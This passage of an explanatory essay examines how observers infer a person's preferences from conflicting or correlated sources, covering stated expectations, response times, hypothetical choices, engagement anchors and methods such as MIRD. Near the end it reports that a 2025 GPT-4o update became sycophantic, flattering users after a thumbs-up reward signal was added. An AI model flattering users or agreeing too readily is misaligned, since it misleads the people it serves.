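In one conversation, Ana may give a language-model assistant several sources of evidence about her preferences, such as requests, choices between suggestions, and complaints that an answer is too long. Some recent systems use a language model to turn such signals into a written description of a person's preferences. In *POPI* (2025), one model writes a short summary of what a user likes, based on signals such as comparisons between answers, and a second model uses the summary to write its replies.

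*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses a person's messages in two ways. A model reads the person's message history, which can reveal lasting tastes, and lists up to five points about how they like an assistant to respond. When the person is unhappy with an answer, the model also rewrites it in light of their next message, which shows what was wrong with that answer.

Ana could read such a summary and object to it, which she could hardly do with the weights of a neural network. But a written summary doesn't specify a likelihood for each source or a β. If Ana asks for early nights and keeps choosing late films, what the model writes will depend on an assumption that perhaps nobody knows.

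Sometimes a model's instructions include the assumption that frequent choices show preferences. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) is about assistants that fill in missing details when they carry out a request. One of its prompts has the model look for values that the user has often chosen before and "assume this is their preference". That is sensible if someone always books an aisle seat. Applied to Ana's evenings, it means assuming that she watches because she wants to, which is the rational account of her behaviour.

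Preferences may also change over time. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models track such changes, using computer-generated conversations with simulated users whose listed preferences are updated as the conversations go on. In one test, GPT-6 Astra identified the current preference 28.5 per cent of the time and chose the earlier one 29.5 per cent of the time. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 63.5 and 19.5 per cent. The length of the history doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. A typical history ran to about 117,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, but both models scored slightly lower when given about 5,300 tokens that still implied the change. GPT-6 Astra scored 27 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent.

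Each simulated user in *HorizonBench* has one current list of preferences, so when old and new evidence conflict, the new evidence is right by design. But Ana's conflict repeats every day, so an assistant that always trusted the latest evidence would conclude at eleven at night that she wanted another episode, and at breakfast that she had wanted to go to bed.

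## Where has a second source replaced an assumption?

The game and robot experiments used extra sources to get closer to a reward function that the researchers already knew. Elsewhere, mostly in economics, researchers have used a new kind of data to drop an assumption, for example by asking people what they expect instead of assuming it. Each method still needs an assumption about how the new data arise, so what matters is whether that assumption is easier to accept than the old one.

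### What people expect

Choices depend on what people want and on what they think will happen. Suppose a late episode is worth 4 to Ana and going to bed is worth 0, but the episode may leave her tired the next day. Let c be how much she minds being tired, and let q be the chance of it that she has in mind when she chooses. The value of watching, as she sees it, is then

4 − q × c

If she watches on 73 per cent of nights and her β is 1, this value is 1, so q × c must be 3. Observing more nights would make the estimate of q × c more precise but would never determine q and c separately.

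Economists usually get round this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, as Manski explains in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). If Ana's sleep records show she is tired after half of her late nights, an observer who makes this assumption will set q to 0.5. But if asked, Ana might say she expects to be tired after only a quarter of them.

| Source of q | q | c | Value of watching at the true odds |
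|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to match the records | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ana's own answer | 0.25 | 12 | −2 |

An assistant should start the episode if her expectations are correct. But if her answer is right, she minds tiredness twice as much as was inferred from the records, and the assistant should dim the lights. She makes the same choices in both cases.

Manski gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski works out what six kinds of proposer would do. Some care only about their own money and others care equally about both players' money, and they hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $12 to split, they would offer:

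| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| 0% for nothing, rising to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| 0% for nothing, rising to 100% for the whole sum | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer $6, so the offer alone doesn't reveal whether someone is fair-minded. Asking proposers how likely they think different offers are to be accepted often would. A proposer who offers $6 but thinks an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of being accepted must be fair-minded, because a selfish person with that belief would offer $3. A proposer who offers $6 and thinks only an offer of the whole sum is sure to be accepted must be selfish. But if a proposer thinks the chance of acceptance rises from zero to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half the sum, both types would offer $6, so knowing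 the belief doesn't help.

A wrong assumption about expectations can also make people seem not to care about something. Manski found that if students ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care how much education will raise their pay. He thinks the assumption that expectations are correct is often implausible. A student trying to work out what a degree is worth has the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. Since the early 1990s, economists have therefore increasingly used surveys to ask people how likely they think events are, such as losing their job.

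The observer still has to assume that Ana acts on the probability she states. She might say 25 per cent at lunch but not think about tomorrow at all when it's eleven at night. She might also have no exact figure in mind, and Manski suggests letting people give a range. If Ana says 20 to 30 per cent, c is between 10 and 15, and at the true odds watching is worth between −3.5 and −1. Going to bed is better throughout that range, so the assistant doesn't need a more exact answer.

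### How long people take to choose

The choice formula assumes that errors follow a particular pattern. Without some assumption of this kind, even unlimited records of what someone chooses reveal nothing about which option they prefer. Suppose Ana picks a comedy over a thriller on 60 per cent of evenings. Economists often describe such choices with a random utility model, in which the comedy's advantage on any one evening is

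v = u(comedy) − u(thriller) + noise

Here u is the lasting value of each film to Ana, and the noise averages zero. She picks the comedy whenever v is positive, which is 60 per cent of the time, but her lasting preference depends on the average of v. If the comedy is better by 1 on 60 evenings out of 100 and the thriller is better by 3 on the other 40, the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so her lasting preference is for the thriller even though she usually picks the comedy.

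*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that asymmetric noise can arise naturally. In its example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. This person takes the certain payment 60 per cent of the time, but in the paper's model the gamble has a slightly higher average utility. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that the certain payment has the higher average utility.

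Response times can replace the assumption about noise because people tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are nearly tied. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in choices between colours or gambles, and in judgments about which of two numbers is larger. If Ana picked the thriller less often but liked it much more on the evenings she did, those choices should have been quick.

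Their main theorem makes this exact. Let p be the share of choices that go to option x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that the person makes within time t. If

p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every t

then u(x) is at least as high as u(y), whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, wherever the observer puts a time limit, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y within it.

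Here are two ways in which Ana might make 100 choices between the comedy and the thriller:

| Time limit | Slow thriller choices: comedy / thriller | Fast thriller choices: comedy / thriller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 / 5 | 5 / 25 |
| 5 seconds | 45 / 20 | 20 / 35 |
| 10 seconds | 55 / 35 | 50 / 39 |
| None | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

If she chooses the thriller slowly, the comedy is ahead at every time limit, so she prefers the comedy. If she chooses the thriller quickly, it is ahead at two and five seconds, and the theorem doesn't show which film she prefers.

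The proof is short. A choice of the comedy within t seconds means that v was at least some size d, and a choice of the thriller within t seconds means that v was at most −d. If the comedy is ahead at every time limit, then for every d, an advantage of at least d is at least as likely for the comedy as for the thriller. The average of v can be written as

average of v = ∫ [P(v ≥ d) − P(v ≤ −d)] dd, over all d from 0 upwards

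The integrand is never negative, so the average isn't either. The observer only needs to know that larger differences produce faster choices, not which d goes with which t.

Applied to a single pair of options, the theorem can confirm that someone prefers what they usually choose, but it can't show that they prefer the other option. This is because, with no time limit, the condition requires x to be chosen at least half the time. An observer also needs many choices between the same two options to estimate both distributions. However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition holds in any data produced by the standard symmetric models, so an observer who uses it loses nothing if those models are right.

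If the observer assumes symmetric noise, they can also use response times to infer preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose Ana picks a comedy over a documentary 60 per cent of the time and over a thriller 80 per cent of the time. For each pair, the observer finds the time by which the comedy choices made so far equal a share 1 − p of all choices for that pair. By that time, Ana has made two-thirds of her comedy choices against the documentary (0.4 / 0.6), or a quarter of those against the thriller (0.2 / 0.8). With symmetric noise, each time corresponds to a value of v equal to twice the average. If the times are six seconds for the documentary and two for the thriller, the comedy's average advantage is smaller over the documentary than over the thriller, so Ana prefers the documentary to the thriller.

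### What timing leaves out

The theorem requires speed and value to be linked in the same way on every evening and for both options. The observer can then treat equally fast choices as equally strong preferences, which puts all evenings on one scale. Choices alone don't provide that scale. If everything mattered twice as much to Ana on Tuesdays, her Tuesday choices would stay the same, but the average of v would change and might change sign. The observer also has to accept that the average over evenings is what Ana prefers, which is natural if v varies because she misjudges the films but less so if her tastes change.

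Timing helps much less with Ana's original problem. When the next episode starts by itself, she can let it run without doing anything, while going to bed means finding the remote. She would therefore be quicker to watch than to stop. If she also watches on 70 per cent of nights, the condition could easily hold, and an observer would conclude that she prefers watching. The theorem allows noise of any shape, but only if it averages zero. The pull of an episode that has already started is a bias, so it shifts the average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies make response times harder to interpret.

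The published version of *Time Will Tell* (2021) also applies its method to data and reports "remarkable" accuracy in predicting choices. This is good evidence that response times carry information about what drives a person's later choices, though that includes any lasting bias.

Research on machine learning has mostly used response times to learn faster from each answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) is built on a simplified version of the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In that model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. *ResponseRank* (2025), which treats response times as a sign of how strong a preference is, gives the usual formula for how fast the evidence builds up:

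drift = β × (u_a − u_b)

In the simplest version, with the thresholds the same distance from the starting point, dividing the difference between the two choice shares by the average response time gives

(share choosing a − share choosing b) / average time = drift / distance to threshold

The right-hand side is proportional to the difference in value, so a learner can estimate preferences by linear regression, which is fast enough for a system that learns while people use it. Here is what the model predicts for two pairs of films, with the distance and the noise both set to 1:

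| Drift | Share choosing the better film | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Ana would probably pick the better film in all 20 choices from each pair, so her choices alone wouldn't show which preference was stronger. Her response times would show this, because she takes about half as long to choose from one pair as from the other.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that this earlier approach needs substantially less data than learning from choices alone. It also presents a method in which small errors in the response-time model don't bias the learned rewards. The method doesn't protect against autoplay, which would make the model wrong about why Ana was quick.

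These methods gain speed by assuming something like a drift-diffusion process, whereas Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used timing to avoid specifying the noise. Other researchers have applied response times to groups, but their results would not show what Ana herself wants. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average utility of people with different preferences, and *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) compares how strongly different populations prefer something in surveys.

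### Hypothetical choices

The rail study corrected survey answers mainly for noise, but people also misjudge or misreport what they would do. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, propose a way to correct for this bias too. They use real choices to learn how the answers relate to behaviour, instead of assuming that people answer accurately. They then use that relationship to predict behaviour in other conditions.

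In its simplest form, the method fits a line through the cases where real choices are available:

real demand = a + b × hypothetical demand

Multiplying b by the change in hypothetical demand then gives the predicted change in real demand.

The researchers tested this in a laboratory at Stanford with 365 people and 189 snacks, each priced at 25 or 75 cents. Some participants made real choices at both prices, knowing that the researchers would pick one choice at random and carry it out during a half-hour wait with no other food. Others made hypothetical choices or rated the snacks on measures such as temptation, health and social approval.

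At 25 cents people chose to buy the average snack 28 per cent of the time, and at 75 cents 20 per cent of the time. The more exact figure for the effect of the higher price was −7.5 percentage points. To imitate ordinary market data, the researchers then kept only one price for each snack and made popular snacks more likely to be expensive. They tried to recover the effect of the price from this reduced record:

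| Method | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real choices at both prices | −7.5 |
| Comparing expensive snacks with cheap ones | −2.5 |
| Taking hypothetical choices at face value | −15.9 |
| Asking people to take the hypothetical questions seriously | −18.8 |
| Using hypothetical choices to predict real ones | −7.9 |
| Using several kinds of answer together | −7.1 to −8.1 |

Comparing expensive snacks with cheap ones made price seem unimportant, because the expensive ones were more popular to begin with. People's hypothetical answers exaggerated the effect of price, but consistently enough to be useful. The estimate of −7.9 implies that a 10-point drop in hypothetical demand went with roughly a 5-point drop in real demand. The method was less accurate with some other questions, such as asking participants to predict what their peers would buy, which gave an estimate of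 −4.7.

The remaining assumption is that answers and real choices are related in the same way at both prices. This seemed to hold in the experiment, where the lines for 25 cents and 75 cents did not differ significantly. It can still fail when the answers fall outside the range of the data. Estimates ranged from −7.7 to −9.3 when the real choices came only from the high price, but from −7.3 to −14.7 when they came only from the low price. Few snacks at 25 cents had hypothetical demand as low as that seen at 75 cents, so some of the models extrapolated.

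Bernheim and colleagues also tested the method on a website where people lend small sums to borrowers, estimating how much faster loans attracted money when a sponsor matched each contribution. A randomised experiment gave an effect of 1.24 on a transformed scale of fundraising speed. Comparing matched loans with unmatched ones gave 2.55, partly because sponsors chose loans that were attractive anyway. Estimates based on hypothetical ratings from 833 online participants came close to the experimental result.

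Other evidence suggests more caution about relying on hypothetical answers alone. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared hypothetical scenarios with five field studies of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. As the title indicates, the answers predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, warns that the usual tests of hypothetical bias measure the wrong thing. If people overstate their purchases by 7 points at every price, their answers overstate demand but still give the right effect of price. If they overstate their purchases at one price and understate them at another, the average can look right even though the effect of price is wrong. Bernheim and colleagues, in a later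 revision of their abstract, describe the method as allowing for hypothetical bias that differs between conditions.

Bernheim and colleagues advise against using the method when each case is a different person, because people may differ in how their answers relate to their actions. A relationship learned from Ben's answers might be wrong for Ana. An observer could instead use many different evenings from Ana's life as the cases. If her television has always started the next episode automatically, the observer could ask her about evenings with and without autoplay, learn from the real evenings how her answers relate to what she does, and predict what she would do with autoplay off. The researchers put the hypothetical questions to separate people so that real choices wouldn't influence the answers, but an observer studying only Ana can't do that.

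Like the rail researchers, Bernheim and colleagues treated real choices as the truth. That suits a seller but not Ana's assistant, because even a perfect prediction would describe Ana's behaviour, including the effect of temptation.

### One signal to interpret the rest

Many websites choose what to show people by predicting whether they will click, reply or share. But people may click out of curiosity and reply because they are angry. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a method for estimating whether users value a post that doesn't require researchers to choose a weight for every behaviour by hand. They tested it on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users about tweets.

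Their model gives every notification a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values it and 0 if not. The aim is to calculate

P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

To connect V with behaviour, the researchers chose one explicit signal, called an anchor. Twitter users could mark a notification "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody ever does this to a notification they value:

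P(V = 1 | See less often) = 0

The anchor helps to interpret other behaviour. Suppose, as a simplified example, that Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value 500 of them. Users click on 350, including 100 of the 500 they don't value. They mark 12 of those 350 "See less often". By assumption, all 12 are among the 100 that users clicked but don't value, so users mark 12 per cent of that group.

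Now suppose that users reply to 100 of the notifications they clicked, and mark 3 of those 100. If the 12 per cent rate also applies to replies, the number they replied to but don't value is

3 / 0.12 = 25

The other 75 must be valuable to them, so a reply indicates value with probability 0.75. The same calculation applies to sharing a tweet or watching a video. A behaviour that rarely goes with "See less often" is stronger evidence of value.

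The calculation has to account correctly for how one behaviour affects another. Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they wanted to see what it was first. If the example ignored this and 8 users pressed "See less often" without opening the notification, the overall rate would be 20 out of 500, or 4 per cent. The estimated number of worthless replies would then be 3 / 0.04 = 75, and a reply would seem to be evidence against value.

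The researchers met this problem in their own data. When their model left out the link between opening a notification and marking it, the probability of value given a click was 0.32, below the 0.5 they had assumed for notifications in general. With the link, these were some of the results:

| Behaviour | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0 |
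| Clicking on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.93 |

The model can also account for combinations of behaviours. A long session on Twitter gave a probability of 0.91 when it followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.64 when it followed a click inside the app, perhaps because the user was already there and might have stayed anyway. A fixed weight for long sessions would miss this difference.

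Milli and colleagues write that their approach needs only one signal whose relationship to value is known, but their proof requires more. They also had to supply the overall share of notifications that users value, and how often users click on notifications they value and on those they don't. They estimated these click rates by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm, assuming that users value none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this method rough. An algorithm designed to get clicks may get more of them without sending more valuable notifications.

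Their evidence that the model works is also limited. They checked whether the probabilities came out in a sensible order, such as replies above clicks. But they had added the missing link after an earlier version gave strange results, so the final version's passing this check is weaker evidence. Comparing the estimates with surveys of what users value, as they suggest, would be a better test. There would also be too little data for one person. Ana might press "See less often" twice a year, so modelling her preferences would require using other users' data and assuming that a reply means the same thing from her as from them.

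### Which assumptions were about facts?

| New data | Assumption dropped | Main assumption left |
|---|---|---|
| Stated expectations | People expect what is actually likely | They act on the probabilities they state |
| Response times | The noise has a particular shape | Larger differences in value make choices faster, and the noise averages zero |
| Hypothetical choices, checked against real ones | People do what they say they would do | Their answers relate to their behaviour in the same way under new conditions |
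| "See less often" | Hand-picked weights for each behaviour | Users never value what they mark |

The assumptions that economists dropped were mainly about facts, such as whether Ana expects to be tired or whether people buy as many snacks as they say they would. Even these claims need normative assumptions, because stating a probability is also behaviour. But once we accept that people usually mean what they say, ordinary evidence can show that an assumption about their expectations is wrong.

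Ana's bias is different. Suppose an observer knew exactly what she expects, and that she would watch on 70 per cent of nights with autoplay and 40 per cent without it. The observer would then know the effect of autoplay on her behaviour, but would still need a normative assumption to call the extra evenings a mistake, as when comparing her actions with her approvals.

Choosing the weights in the Twitter study was a normative decision about how far each behaviour shows what a user values. Milli and colleagues replaced more than a dozen such decisions with one about "See less often" and a few about the overall share of valuable notifications. Of these cases, theirs is the closest to the reduction Martin hoped for. They rejected "Favorite" as the anchor because people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

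When the model relies on fewer assumptions, each one matters more. Ana might mark a series "See less often" because she loves it but wants to sleep more. If many people did the same, the model would underestimate the value of that series and of every behaviour that tends to go with it.

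## What happens when sources conflict or share an error?

When two sources conflict, combining them in the usual way can make an observer nearly certain of a preference that neither source supports. Suppose an observer is estimating how much better going to bed is for Ana than watching another episode. Her actions point to −3 and her approvals to 3, and the observer gives both estimates a standard error of 1. Multiplying the two likelihoods, with no prior opinion about the answer, produces a bell curve with

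mean = (−3 + 3) / 2 = 0

variance = 1 / 2

The observer is now almost sure that Ana hardly cares either way. Under the curve, the probability of a difference of more than 2 in either direction is less than 0.5 per cent, although it was about 84 per cent based on each source alone. The curve would be exactly the same if both sources had pointed to 0, so it doesn't show that they conflict.

The observer could have found the problem by comparing the estimates first. If both models were right, chance would produce a gap of 6 or more only about twice in 100,000 attempts, so at least one is almost certainly wrong.

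### Keeping more possibilities open

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof looked for a better way to handle such conflicts in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021). Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in. They want the observer to become less certain about what Alice prefers, rather than choose between these explanations.

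They start from two finished reward functions, one from each source. A common method is to add the two together, but this can discard something that both sources support. Say that a reward function inferred from Ana's actions counts only hours of television, one inferred from her approvals counts only hours of reading, and she has three possible evenings:

| Evening | Television | Reading | Phones her sister |
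|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours | None | Yes |
| B | None | 3 hours | Yes |
| C | 2 hours | 2 hours | No |

The actions lead to evening A and the approvals to evening B, and both include the phone call. The sum leads to evening C, which scores 4 instead of 3 and is the only one without the call.

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of rewards:

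1. Pick a share b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a batch of courses of behaviour. Each one pursues the first reward function with probability b, and otherwise the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole batch.
4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a collection of possible reward functions.

They prove that every reward function in the collection leads to behaviour somewhere between the two originals:

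F = αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂

Here F lists the expected amount of each feature, such as hours of television, and α is between 0 and 1. If both original reward functions lead to evenings with a phone call, so does every reward function in the collection. A machine that follows any of them also does at least as well, by the person's true preferences, as it would by following the worse of the two originals.

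A variant called MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual weights. In step 2 it also uses reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other. The two versions meet different aims:

| Aim | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Include every way of taking each weight from one source or the other | No | Yes |
| Include every trade-off that lies between those of the two sources | Not in general | Yes |
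| Keep any behaviour that both sources lead to | Yes | Only if every mixture of their weights leads to it too |
| Give the behaviour favoured by each source similar weight | Yes | Yes |

When two sources conflict, the person may want something between the options they suggest. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. Her past purchases suggest the $1 flight and her statement suggests the $9 flight, but she may well want one of the two in between. An assistant should treat those as possibilities too and ask her which flight she prefers.

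Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated cook in a small grid world. The cook can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo these steps. It avoids steps that would make it hard to pursue a reward function that might be right. One source gave cake a reward of 3, the other gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. With MIRD, the cook made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because one mixture of the two sources' weights rewards only pasta. With the sum of the two reward functions, it made cake or toast.

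Whether the cook should make dough depends on how likely it is that both sources are wrong about the favourite food. The researchers point out that a method that learns more when sources agree offers less protection when both are wrong. A method can also be too cautious. When both sources rewarded cake, the bell-curve method still put the chance that the person disliked cake at about 22 per cent, and the cook didn't make any. These were toy problems, mostly with rewards chosen by hand, and the researchers didn't test whether a machine could then resolve the conflict by asking questions.

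### Options the person never had

Sources may also conflict because the observer is wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. The shopper doesn't notice a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

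The inferred preference can even be the reverse of the true one. Imagine that Ana is at a friend's house, where the only buses home leave at midnight and at one, and she takes the midnight bus. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two possibilities, that each hour later makes the evening worse for her by 1 or better by 1, and assumes a β of 1. The conclusion depends on the assumed timetable:

| Buses the observer thinks she could take | Probability that she likes early nights |
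|---|---|
| Midnight and one (correct) | 0.73 |
| Ten, eleven and midnight | 0.12 |
| Ten, eleven, midnight and one | 0.27 |

With the second timetable, she seems to have turned down two earlier buses to take the latest one.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of a robot's mistakes about a person's choice set, using simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. The results were worst when the robot's version of the choice set included the best route, which the person lacked, and left out some options the person had. Regret then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case. It averaged only 0.23 when the robot's version included all the person's options plus a better route that the person lacked.

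They therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set. In the bus example, adding the one o'clock bus helps, but the observer still reaches the wrong conclusion. A small mistake can matter too. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set had one extra route that avoided both the goal and the lava. The resulting regret was 0.67.

Such a mistake could mislead an observer who compares actions with approvals. If Ana approves of early nights but seems to choose the latest bus, the observer may conclude that her actions are biased, when the error is in the timetable. The observer could discover this by asking her when the buses run. Freedman and colleagues likewise suggest that robots could ask the person about unlikely combinations of choices and options.

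### Asking the person

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that general questions about values often get incomplete and hypothetical answers. They suggest observing what people do and how they justify it, then asking about specific cases when an estimate of their values looks wrong. For instance, a software agent might ask someone why she voted for a particular proposal.

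In a 2020 Dutch consultation on energy policy, 1,376 people distributed 100 points among six options for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, such as leaving energy to the market or letting residents organise it themselves, and 876 of them gave a written reason for at least one choice. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used these choices and reasons to estimate how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

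To estimate values from choices alone, the researchers linked a value to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mentioned the value. A person's score for a value is the total points they gave to the options linked to it. Someone who gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points would score 80 for cooperation, which is linked to the first three options and the last.

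Their main method for handling conflicts gives priority to reasons. Suppose a person's choices imply that they rank cost-effectiveness above cooperation, but they support an option by writing only about cooperation. The method removes the link between cost-effectiveness and that option for that person, then recalculates the scores. This relies on the philosophical view that if people choose by weighing their values, those values will appear in the reasons they give. This normative assumption is open to doubt, because people can also invent respectable reasons afterwards.

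Two evaluators read some participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the method combining choices and reasons matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as the method using choices alone. However, cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so the choices-only method ranked it first, or joint first, for everyone. The combined method did only slightly better than reasons alone. The evaluators' judgments were also an unreliable standard, because nobody asked the participants themselves and the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made.

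Liscio and colleagues also tested a strategy for choosing whom to ask. It was to pick the people whose choices implied a ranking most different from the one their reasons implied, and ask them whether the software had labelled their reasons correctly. Their answers then helped train a language model that labels everyone else's reasons. The researchers simulated the answers using labels that annotators had already assigned, and found that the strategy did no better than picking people at random.

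This is partly because the strategy tended to pick people who had written very little. If someone gives only one short reason, most values tie in the ranking based on reasons, so that ranking looks very different from the one based on choices. The measure was therefore detecting missing information as well as conflict. An observer comparing Ana's actions with her approvals could also mistake missing information for conflict if she had approved of only one or two evenings.

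Asking the person whether the software has understood their reason can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't resolve a real inconsistency. In that case, the researchers suggest helping the person reflect and letting them change their choice or add a reason. If Ana says on reflection that she prefers sleep, her answer is useful evidence, but it may have the same bias as her earlier approvals.

### Errors that two sources share

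Conflict at least warns the observer that something is wrong. A shared error gives no warning. Let w be how much better bed really is for Ana, s a bias that affects both sources, and a and b the errors that affect only her actions or only her approvals:

estimate from actions = w + s + a

estimate from approvals = w + s + b

average = w + s + (a + b) / 2

gap = a − b

The shared error s remains in full in the average of the two estimates but cancels out of the gap between them. Suppose w is 2, but Ana neglects tomorrow both when she acts and when she approves, so s is −3. With no other errors, both estimates are −1, which implies that she should watch, although going to bed is better. An unbiased person who preferred watching by 1 would produce the same two estimates, so their agreement doesn't change the odds between these two explanations.

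More sources may not help much. If each source's bias has a standard deviation of 1 and any two biases have a correlation of 0.5, the average of n sources has a typical error of

√(0.5 + 0.5 / n)

When the sources' biases are correlated, the error is 0.87 for two sources and 0.71 for a hundred. An observer who assumed the biases were independent would expect an error of only 0.1 from a hundred sources.

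MIRD can't correct a shared error either. If the reward functions inferred from Ana's actions and approvals both lead to another episode, every reward function in MIRD's collection does too.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The following month, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

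OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the positive results. But if people enjoy flattery both when they rate answers and when they try a new model, a successful trial is poor evidence that the ratings are sound. The expert testers' unease was more informative because they judged the model's behaviour in a different way.

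### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies have more evidence about what people do than about what they approve of. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

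Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting behaviour such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order. Yet participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they made people feel worse about their opponents (0.17).

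The researchers then took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore reduce one bias and strengthen another, although 20 tweets are too few to show what a platform could do with all the tweets available to it.

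Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on the same platform, now called X, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 Americans about their personal values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm tended to promote.

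Different kinds of engagement had different relationships with people's values:

| Compared with a person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but Epstein and colleagues cite a published version of the algorithm that gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suggest that people argue with posts they dislike, and that the algorithm treats these replies as interest and shows them more such posts. The study doesn't establish that this happens, and its records of engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the correlation for the algorithm was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still negative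 for Democrats (−0.20).

The earlier Twitter study, which used "See less often" to interpret other behaviour, treated a reply as strong evidence that someone valued a notification. The findings are compatible, since people might value arguing with a post that offends their principles. But they suggest that an observer should keep replies separate from likes instead of counting both as engagement.

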